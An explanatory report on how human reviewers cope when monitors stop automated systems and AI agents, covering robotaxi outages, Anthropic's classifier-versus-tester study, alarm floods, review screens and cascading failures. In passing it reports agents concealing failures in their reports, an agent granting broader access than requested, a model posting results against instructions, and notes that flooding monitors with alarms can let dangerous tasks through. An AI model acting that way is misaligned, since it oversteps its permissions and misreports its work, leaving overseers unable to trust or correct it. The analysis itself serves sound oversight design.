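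Reserve staff have to be able to work during the event that makes them necessary. Those who live in the blacked-out city may have no power or internet at home. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings said that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

The company can also take on less new work as the queue grows. If it halved its agents' work after the burst, stops would fall to about 83 an hour and the backlog would clear in just over two and a half hours. But this would also postpone about 54,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless, and delay the people waiting for that work.

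This works best early on. A robotaxi company that stops accepting passengers when a tenth of its remote staff's usual spare capacity is gone can still bring most of its cars back. Once the cars are blocking junctions, refusing new passengers does little to clear the way for ambulances. But an early suspension will sometimes be unnecessary, and in a blackout it takes away transport when people have few alternatives. San Francisco's regional trains and light rail also had to cut services that day.

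### Which stop to review first

Reviewers usually take stops in order of arrival, which is fair but can be dangerous. The stop has already interrupted whatever the agent was doing, so the relevant time to harm is how long the task can stay paused before the pause itself causes damage. A car blocking an ambulance has almost no time, so it needs review before a car that stopped earlier in a parking bay and can wait all night.

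Suppose a tenth of the invented company's stops need a review within ten minutes. If reviewers take the burst in order of arrival, they start too late on 44 of its 50 urgent tasks, and on about 130 more over the next eight hours. If they take urgent tasks first, those wait less than half a minute on average. The other tasks wait only slightly longer than they would in order of arrival. The last ordinary task in the burst waits about 98 minutes instead of 90.

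It is hard to know which stopped tasks are urgent. Waymo's cars could not be expected to detect an ambulance two streets away, but the city's dispatchers knew it was there, and they were on hold. A separate line for emergency services, with dedicated staff, would have given the company the information it needed to order its queue by urgency. Because cars can block one another, as Smith points out, reviewers should also handle a stop that holds up ten others before any of the ten.

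An ordering system can also leave low-ranked tasks waiting indefinitely if urgent ones keep arriving. The usual remedy is to raise a task's rank as it waits. If teams can mark their own tasks as urgent, they will soon mark most of them.

### One decision for many stops

Of the 500 stops in the burst, about 333 come from the shared cause and the other 167 are the usual hourly load. If a reviewer could recognise the 333 as one problem and settle them together, the twenty reviewers would have no backlog. Waymo's new blackout marker works similarly, settling in advance a question that would otherwise come separately from hundreds of cars.

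The risk is that a mistake also applies to all 333 stops. One of them may look like the others but have a different cause. If correct alarms were as common in the group as they usually are, about one in 450, the group would have a 52% chance of containing at least one. Checking a sample hardly helps. If the group contained one harmful case, a reviewer who looked at 20 of the 333 stops would have only a 6% chance of finding it.

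Grouping tasks is safer when the reviewer's decision covers only what the tasks have in common. If a blackout has darkened every signal in a district, a reviewer can tell all the stopped cars at once, but each car must still check its own junction for pedestrians before it moves. Similarly, a reviewer could tell all the agents that a website's layout has changed without approving the payments they were about to make there.

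### When the time runs out

A time limit prevents a task from waiting forever. When the limit expires, the system applies its default, such as cancelling the task, letting it continue or handing it to a simpler program. With a 15-minute limit, the system would apply the default to about 250 tasks in the burst without a review.

If the default is to continue, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 250 is harmful, again assuming one correct alarm in 450. Continuing by default also gives an attacker a reason to cause an alarm flood, since a dangerous task will proceed if reviewers don't reach it in time. Cancelling is safer in that respect but discards about 250 pieces of legitimate work, and stopping partway may ruin some of it. The default should therefore vary with the task. An agent can usually keep editing a draft that its user can restore, while a large payment should stay blocked.

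Waymo's cars had no such limit, as far as the company's account shows. A better default might be for a car stopped at a dark signal to take its turn after a minute if it can see that the junction is clear, as a human driver would. A car that cannot see well enough could pull over if it has room. Both are riskier than getting a prompt answer from a person, but a car that stays in the junction also creates a danger that grows with every minute.

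### Rules made in advance

A policy for blackouts should be in place before one happens. Cummings told Axios that this blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. SFMTA also describes an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response, and the problem was solved only after the mayor sent a text.

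A rule made in advance might require the company to suspend rides when a certain share of a district's signals go dark, and specify who calls the city and where the cars should park. Drills can show whether the rule works. Matthew Wansley and Smith propose, in a paper quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Koopman wants proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. SFMTA asks for emergency plans with requirements that increase with fleet size, since a larger fleet can block more streets.

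California has adopted some rules of this kind. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), three days before the cars ran out of battery in the holiday traffic. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter up with the state after that incident.

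The 30-second rule would have ended the long waits on the hotline, but it only limits the time taken to answer the phone, and the ambulance needed someone to move the car. Similarly, a company can order its fleet out of an area within two minutes even if the cars are stuck in gridlock and cannot leave. A limit on how long a car may block an emergency vehicle would measure the harm more directly, but companies would have to pay for recovery crews near every part of the city they serve.

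The CPUC has moved more slowly on stoppages. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, has headings on permits, exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but none on the blackout. SFMTA had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to publish the number, length and location of stoppages. Without those figures, the city doesn't know how long the cars were stopped during the blackout, which it needs to know to plan for another.

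## How well people judge a stopped system

A person who reviews a stopped task can make the same two errors as the monitor, releasing something harmful or cancelling something harmless. Even an immediate review helps only if the reviewer's decisions are better than those a machine or a fixed rule would have made.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested people against its auto mode classifier in 2026. When auto mode is off, Claude Code asks the user to approve or refuse its commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

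The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. If blocking a command required both to object, they would have stopped only 137, or 13%. A company uses the second arrangement whenever it lets a person release what a monitor has stopped. Reviewers as inattentive as these testers would release about 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had caught.

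Real reviewers should do better, because a stop warns them that something may be wrong and the testers had no such warning. But they would have to do a lot better. Suppose that in the invented company, with 4,000 false stops and about nine correct ones a day, cancelling a harmless task costs $50 in lost work and a harmful action costs $50,000. Cancelling every stopped task without review would cost $200,000 a day. Reviewers who released all the harmless tasks and 85% of the harmful ones would cost the company about $380,000 a day, before their wages. They would have to catch at least 55% of the harmful tasks to be better than cancelling everything.

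The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers saw it late. Fatigue cannot be the main problem, since even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

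Anthropic designed this comparison and sells the product that won it. The test used the kind of commands that the classifier is meant to block. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, but people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points, so chance is not a serious concern. The artificial setting could easily have lowered the testers' score, but it would have to account for a 75-point gap to reverse the result.

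A more important gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the classifier or the testers refused harmless commands in this study. The published results cover only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.9%. The 3% that users refuse probably includes many commands that are harmless but not what they wanted.

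The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live customer database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

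These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual and 2,625 automatic sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Sessions in auto mode tend to run longer unattended, which could well produce more flags. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers of sessions, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

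Despite its results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if the user studies one important change with care, but much less sense if the change is the sixtieth prompt they have seen that afternoon.

### Why people stop answering alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) found something similar with simpler alarms. Alarms interrupted 138 students while they did a task that required concentration and coordination. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine students in ten answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest answered either all of them or none.

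Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works badly even for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers three quarters of them, without knowing which are true, is right only 62.5% of the time and misses a quarter of the real emergencies. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches misses three quarters of the real emergencies.

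The alarms in the invented company are far less reliable than any in this experiment, since only one in 450 is correct. If reviewers matched that rate, they would take one stop in 450 seriously and catch a harmful action about once every 50 days. This extrapolates far beyond the students' behaviour, but it suggests why a reviewer may not treat a stop as much of a warning. The students could ignore an alarm, but a stopped task stays stopped until the reviewer decides, and the easiest way for her to get rid of it is to release it unread.

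False alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied the alerts that warn air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but the study found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar and often act before the alert comes, so they can check it against evidence they already have. A reviewer who sees only a warning and two buttons cannot make that check and has to either trust the monitor or disregard it.

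### Alarm floods in control rooms

An *alarm flood* is a burst of more alarms than the people on duty can handle. For process plants such as refineries, IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines the start of a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and its end as fewer than five in ten minutes.

The Safety Centre, which belongs to a British institution of chemical engineers, takes its alarm targets from the American standard ISA-18.2 and from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), *Alarm Systems* (latest edition 2024). Both recommend an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, which is roughly how long an operator is expected to need to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant respond. ISA-18.2 also recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its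 time in an alarm flood.

Many plants have been nowhere near these targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with actual figures from several industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share marked high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

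The problem in the last row makes the others worse, because when more than a third of alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps an operator decide which to deal with first.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE wrote in its investigation report that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

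The operators also had a false picture of the plant. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the displays gave no overview of the process and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Unlike another 275 lines of text, a display comparing the flow into and out of each vessel could have exposed the blockage.

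People can stop paying attention to alarms at rates far below the oil and gas average in the table. The Energy Institute describes a gas plant in Australia where explosions killed two people on 25 September 1998. Its operators routinely ignored alarms, although they received only 300 to 400 on ordinary days, less than a third of that average. During one incident they received 8,500.

These targets are rules of thumb. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, but warns that the published targets need more research on human performance. By these targets, the invented company's reviewers seem to have too much to do. With twenty on duty, each gets about eight stops an hour. Reducing that to six an hour, or one every ten minutes, would require 28 reviewers.

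A refinery keeps running as its alarms pile up, but a stopped task can wait in a queue, so reviewers don't have to look at 275 things at once. However, seeing hundreds of tasks waiting puts pressure on them to work faster, and releasing a task is usually quicker than investigating it.

### Losing the skill to judge

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the people who supervise it get less practice, yet they have to step in when the job is hardest, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents.

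A clerk who has paid suppliers by hand for years knows that they seldom change banks, and that a change just before a large payment is suspicious. If she spends the next two years approving an agent's payments, she may lose the habit of noticing such changes. A colleague who joins after the agent has taken over may never develop it.

The evidence is stronger for automation in general than for AI agents. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive, and on early research such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures how many harmful actions an experienced reviewer misses after a year in the job. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent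 takes actions that people have to authorise. This difference shows that the reviewer's job is harder, but not that people get worse at it.

A careless approval can also do damage later. AI companies often train models on people's reactions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write whatever tired people approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the awkward details. The reviewer would then see less of what she needs, approve more readily and give even worse feedback. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

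Reviewers can keep their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. If the twenty reviewers at the invented company spent a tenth of their time on this, the company would need about 22 to keep the same number on duty.

The company also has to find out whether its reviewers still notice danger, and real cases are too rare to measure this. At ten reviews an hour, a reviewer would see one harmful task about every five or six eight-hour shifts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. One planted case per shift would give about twenty results per reviewer in a month. Anthropic's experiment is a good model because approving its dangerous prompts could do no harm. A company can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Both methods are a form of workplace surveillance,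 as Mitchell and colleagues point out, and managers could misuse the results to judge staff on other matters.

### What a review screen must show

HSE expects an alarm to alert people, inform them and guide what they do next. It also expects each alarm to have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If a warning only alerts the reviewer, she has to guess what is wrong and what to do.

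For a stopped task, she needs to know what triggered the stop and what the agent has already done, or she cannot tell whether there is damage to repair. She also has to know what is still pending, because that is what she would be releasing. What happens if nobody acts determines how long she can take. Finally, she has to know which choices she has. The table shows two versions of a screen for the agent that picked up a forged account number while paying suppliers, with invented details:

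| What the reviewer needs to know | A screen that gives too little | A screen that gives enough |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the stop | "Possible financial risk" | The account number for Dale Foods differs from the one in its last 14 payments. It came from an e-mail that arrived at 9:12 today. |
| What the agent has already done | Nothing | The bank confirms 120 payments. None went to the new account. |
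| What is still pending | "Task paused" | 81 payments. One would go to the new account, and the other 80 use numbers already on file. |
| What happens if nobody acts | Nothing | All 81 payments miss the bank's deadline at 4 p.m. |
| Which choices exist | "Continue" or "Cancel" | Hold the one payment and release the other 80, hold all 81, or call Dale Foods on the number in its contract |

With the first screen, the reviewer has to search the records herself or guess. Choosing "Continue" could pay a thief, and choosing "Cancel" would delay payments to 80 genuine suppliers. With the second screen, she can release the 80 payments within a minute or two and then make the phone call, without needing to understand how the agent works.

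The account of what the agent has done should come from outside systems, in this case the bank's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed their failures, and a report from an agent that monitors have just stopped is especially unreliable.

The screen should also show the request next to the action. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role that gave full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch. A person shown only the role's name might well have approved it, but few people would miss the problem if the screen put "You asked for: permission to read bills" directly above "This grants: control of everything".

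People tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before they have formed a view, so a note that the stop is "probably a false alarm" could be worse than no explanation. A company can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the monitor's output. This slows each review, and people may dislike it, so it is best kept for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

### How OpenAI's page compares

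When OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can open a page headed "Review findings". OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells the user to read the explanation there and compare it with what she meant the agent to do. She may also want to check the agent's recent changes and tool use. If she believes the agent followed her instructions safely, she can let it continue where that option exists, and the monitor stays on. If she can't decide, she should leave the task stopped.

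This covers the trigger and the choices, but the user has to work out what the agent has done, and the guidance doesn't mention pending work or the consequences of doing nothing. Leaving a task stopped when in doubt is good advice for a half-written report, but it can cause a loss if the agent was halfway through a payment. The user should therefore first check whether the agent was in the middle of something.

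In some cases, such as on mobile phones and for customers who use *zero data retention*, under which the company does not keep the content of their requests, OpenAI gives no detailed explanation. The chat ends and cannot resume, and OpenAI recommends that the user review the work already done. She then has to look for a problem without knowing what kind it is. She can at least start with OpenAI's three examples of what its monitor checks for, which are sending sensitive data, accessing it and making destructive changes.

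OpenAI suggests that companies building agents on its models also build a review screen, but it does not supply one, so people who use those agents depend on the company that built them for the screen. Because a blocked conversation cannot resume, the reviewer's job is to find and repair any damage and decide whether someone should start the task again.

On OpenAI's page, the user judges her own agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend against letting people oversee work from which they benefit, and a user who wants her task finished has a reason to click "continue". But she also knows better than anyone what she asked for, which is useful because Anthropic's classifier made most of its errors by wrongly treating actions as approved by the user. A question such as "Did you want this report to be public?" draws on that knowledge, whereas the classifier is better than she is at judging whether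 a long technical command is safe.

Anthropic's experiment offers little support for this division of labour so far, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. But the testers were working on somebody else's invented project, so they had few intentions of their own to compare with the commands. A fairer test would involve people's own work and include questions about its purpose.

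### Fewer and larger decisions

One explanation for the poor results is that companies ask people for decisions too often and about things that are too small. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. They appear to read plans much more carefully.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a plan covers many commands. A user who independently refuses 3% of prompts also has a 39% chance of refusing at least one of 16. So if a plan leads to 16 or more commands, users may object just as often over the same work when they approve each command separately. Approving a plan still lets them make one decision instead of 16, before anything has happened.

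A user may also reject a plan without noticing any danger in it, because she prefers another design or has changed her mind. Hiding a dangerous step in a plan would test the claim directly, but Anthropic has not published a version of its experiment that does this. The 17% rate among fresh testers suggests that fewer interruptions alone may not help much.

An agent may also depart from a plan that someone has read carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The OpenAI model that published its contest results on GitHub had been clearly told to post them only to Slack, so approving a plan with the same instruction would not have prevented the post. A plan is more useful if the monitor compares each action with it and stops the agent when the two differ. The reviewer then has a specific question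 to answer, such as whether the agent may post to a site that isn't in the plan.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose that people make more decisions before the agent starts, by setting its rules and values and the conditions under which it must ask, and then inspect the records afterwards and revise the rules. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She cannot approve each reply, but she could decide once that the agent may schedule meetings with colleagues and must ask her before it tells a journalist anything about unpublished work.

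This is a philosophical argument, and Baum and colleagues have not tested whether people are better at writing rules than at making decisions. They recognise that a rule may fail to express what its author meant, that the agent may not follow it and that the author may believe she has more control than she does. A bad rule also does damage every time it applies, not just once like a bad approval. But a rule's author can spend a day on it, ask a colleague and test it on last month's records.

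Good rules would also give reviewers more time to judge each stop. Suppose the rules cut the invented company's false stops from 4,000 a day to 400 without letting any more harm through. The 400 hours that reviewers now spend each day would then allow nearly an hour for each stop, instead of six minutes. A reviewer would still see a harmful task only about once in six shifts.

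## When one stop overloads other systems

When a system stops, its work may pass to other systems. If the extra work overloads them and they stop too, their work passes to the remaining systems. Engineers call this a *cascade*.

Suppose that *N* equal units share a load evenly. If one stops and the load stays the same, each of the others has to carry

*N* / (*N* − 1)

times as much as before. Five power lines running at 85% of their limit go to 106% when one disconnects. If the overload disconnects another, the last three go to 142%. At 75%, the loss of one line takes the other four to only 94%, and nothing more happens.

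To survive the loss of *k* units, the group has to keep a share *k*/*N* of its total capacity free. The highest safe load is the rest:

| Units sharing the load | Highest safe load if one may stop | Highest safe load if two may stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% |

A large group can manage with little reserve only if its units stop one at a time. If a faulty update stops 20 of 100 servers, the group needs a 20% reserve, the same as five power lines that lose one. Loads also seldom spread evenly. Electricity flows mostly along the paths of least resistance, so one line can exceed its limit while others still have spare capacity.

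### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces how the failure spread from northern Ohio.

Starting at 3:05 p.m., high-voltage lines there touched trees that the power company had not cut back. This caused short circuits, and the lines disconnected, as they should have. Their power moved to other lines. At 4:05:57 p.m. one of these, the Sammis-Star line, disconnected although it had no fault.

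A *protective relay*, a device that monitors for short circuits, disconnected the line. A common type divides the line's voltage by its current. In a short circuit, the voltage drops and the current rises sharply, so the result is very low. A heavy overload also lowers the result. For example, if the current rises by 50% and the voltage falls by 10%, the result is 60% of its usual value.

Each relay of this type covers three zones. The first two are for faults on the line itself or just beyond it. The third reaches much further and acts as a backup, disconnecting the line after a second or two if the equipment nearer the fault has failed to act. Its long reach also makes it the most likely to respond to an overload as if it were a distant fault. Sammis-Star was carrying more than its emergency limit at low voltage, and its relay disconnected it, as its settings required.

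In the next four and a half minutes, thirteen more important lines disconnected in the same way. Each loss put more load on the remaining lines, until power surged across several states and generators began to disconnect to prevent damage. By 4:13 p.m. more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

An overloaded line fails gradually, heating up, stretching and sagging until it touches something. One smaller Ohio line carried 160 to 180% of its normal limit for 20 minutes that afternoon before it disconnected. The task force estimated that, without the mistaken relay trips, other lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and that the slower decline could have given staff between 15 minutes and an hour to act, though it acknowledged that nobody could calculate the delay precisely. It concluded that the relays had "greatly expanded and accelerated" the blackout's spread but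 had not caused the blackout.

Staff could have used that time for *load shedding*, deliberately cutting off some customers to save the supply to the rest. In the example of the five lines at 85%, cutting demand by 6% after the first loss would bring the other four back to their limit. Northeast Ohio had no equipment to do this automatically when the voltage fell. The task force's simulations suggest that such equipment might have acted within about three minutes of the loss of Sammis-Star and reduced or prevented the later overloads. A different automatic system cut off about 1,750 megawatts of demand around Cleveland, but only after the area had lost its main connections, and by then it was not enough.

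Some disconnections also limited the damage. When lines north of Lake Superior disconnected, the far northwest of Ontario was separated from the rest of the province but kept its power because it was still connected to Manitoba and Minnesota. Most of New England separated from the grid and kept its power because it generated about as much as it used. Cutting off part of a grid protects that part only if it can still meet its demand afterwards.

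### How the relay rules changed

In February 2004 NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, told owners to check the third-zone settings on all lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The task force wanted the check to include important smaller lines and any second-zone relays set to reach as far as the third zone. It also asked for settings that balanced protecting individual equipment against preserving the grid.

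A binding rule took more than six years, with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approving it in March 2010. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) requires owners to set relays that respond to load according to specific criteria, while making sure the relays still detect real faults. Under the main criterion, a relay must not disconnect a line carrying up to 150% of the current it can bear for about four hours, even if the voltage is 15% below normal.

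This gives people time to relieve an overload, but it wears the line more. Designers of software stops can apply the same idea. Slow replies and missed deadlines are normal in an overload, so a monitor that treats them as signs of misconduct would stop agents just when the remaining agents have the least spare capacity to take over their work.

### Pausing one market while others trade

Stock exchanges have tried pauses of very different lengths and scopes, so they offer a natural experiment, though without a control group. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much of the selling took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, one fund manager had set a program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,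 whatever the price. When other traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, the volume rose, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic stop at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Drum (2010), drawing on the official report, writes that selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange was judging its own mechanism, but the SEC (2010) also dated the rebound to the pause in slides it presented at a meeting with the futures regulator.

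FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, so the recovery can't have come from the end of that selling. Prices had fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, so they might have recovered without the pause, and a single case can't show whether the pause caused the recovery.

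According to FOW, a second crisis began in individual shares at 2:45, just as the futures market was about to recover. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in a share whose price moved too fast, but other exchanges could keep trading it. Urgent orders went to those exchanges, where there might be few serious buyers. Some exchanges also declared "self-help", which let them bypass a competitor that was responding too slowly, and this diverted even more orders.

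The E-Mini trades on only one exchange, so a pause there stopped all trading in it, but when a share trades on several exchanges, a pause on one can move the selling to the others without reducing it. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that the disruption "was exacerbated by disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges". She was presenting preliminary findings, which Euromoney describes as working hypotheses. They support the claim that uneven pauses did harm, but not any particular estimate of the harm.

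### A thousand halts in one morning

After the flash crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on a limit on how far the price of a single share could move before trading in it paused. The new pauses applied on every exchange at once, so sellers could no longer avoid them by trading on another exchange. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper by executives of the fund manager BlackRock, calls 24 August 2015 the first true test of the reforms.

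Before trading opened on Monday, August 24, 2015, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 5% from Friday's close, and the E-Mini had reached the lowest price its rules allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). After the opening, hundreds of securities hit their price limits. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like ordinary ones, but 1,278 is probably the total for all securities. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in such funds, about 85% of the day's total.

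An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the basket's value because traders exploit any gap. If the fund costs $95 and its shares are worth $100, they buy the fund and sell the shares. When trading in some of those shares has halted, traders can't tell what the basket is worth, and they can't sell all of it. They then offer less for the fund to protect themselves, its price falls further, and trading in the fund may halt too.

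SEC chair Mary Jo White told investors' representatives that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning. The Trade reports that SEC researchers blamed opening procedures and trading rules for worsening the volatility. The halts were probably only part of the trouble, because many shares had also opened late. The reform had solved one problem by making each pause apply everywhere, but it still paused each security separately, even though the funds depended on the prices of other securities.

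### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

If traders know that the market will halt after a certain fall, some may sell early to avoid being trapped. This supposed pull toward the threshold is called the *magnet effect*. Suppose selling now would cost an investor 1% compared with waiting for a better price, but being trapped by a halt would cost her 10%. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a halt is above 10%. Her sale pushes the price down and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a mathematical model in which trading halts could increase price swings in this way.

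The most famous example is the *circuit breaker*, an automatic halt for the whole stock market, that China introduced in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the first threshold soon after one o'clock and the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell from the first threshold to the second in about two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator withdrew the mechanism that night, after four trading days, and acknowledged that it had produced something of a magnet effect.

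The speed of the second falls fits that explanation. With only two percentage points left before trading stopped for the day, anyone who hesitated risked having to wait until the next day to sell. But investors had other reasons to sell. China had published weak manufacturing figures, its currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with the circuit breaker gone, the index fell again, by about 5%.

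Evidence from price limits on individual shares is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay reported in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit. They found only weak evidence that prices fell faster as they approached the lower limit, where the danger of a panic would be greatest.

The US market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it halted trading on four days. On three of them, the index reached the 7% threshold within six minutes of the opening, once after a second. Prices had already fallen overnight, so we can learn little from those halts about whether traders rushed to sell as the index neared the threshold during the day.

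After the halts, the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of the four days, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. That close is weaker evidence than it seems, because a 13% fall after 3:25 p.m. does not trigger a halt. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members had a stake in the rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

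The American thresholds are six percentage points apart instead of two, and the second one does not stop trading for the rest of the day, so traders had less reason to hurry after a halt. The comparison suggests that a magnet effect depends on how near the next threshold is and how long people expect it to keep them from trading, though two countries in different crises are not enough to prove it.

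### Requests that come back

A computer service that cannot answer a request usually returns an error, and the program that sent the request often tries again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in the company's guide for engineers, shows how these retries multiply. A user's click may pass through three layers of software before it reaches a database. If each layer makes up to four attempts, and the database refuses them all, one click can produce

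4 × 4 × 4 = 64

attempts on the database. None of the three layers has an extreme setting, and the team in charge of one may not know that the other two also retry.

Retries can turn a slight overload into a serious one. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which are retried a second later along with 10,100 new ones. It then refuses 200, then 300, and so on. If this continued for a minute, the server would receive about 16,100 requests a second and refuse 6,100, although new demand exceeded its limit by only 1%.

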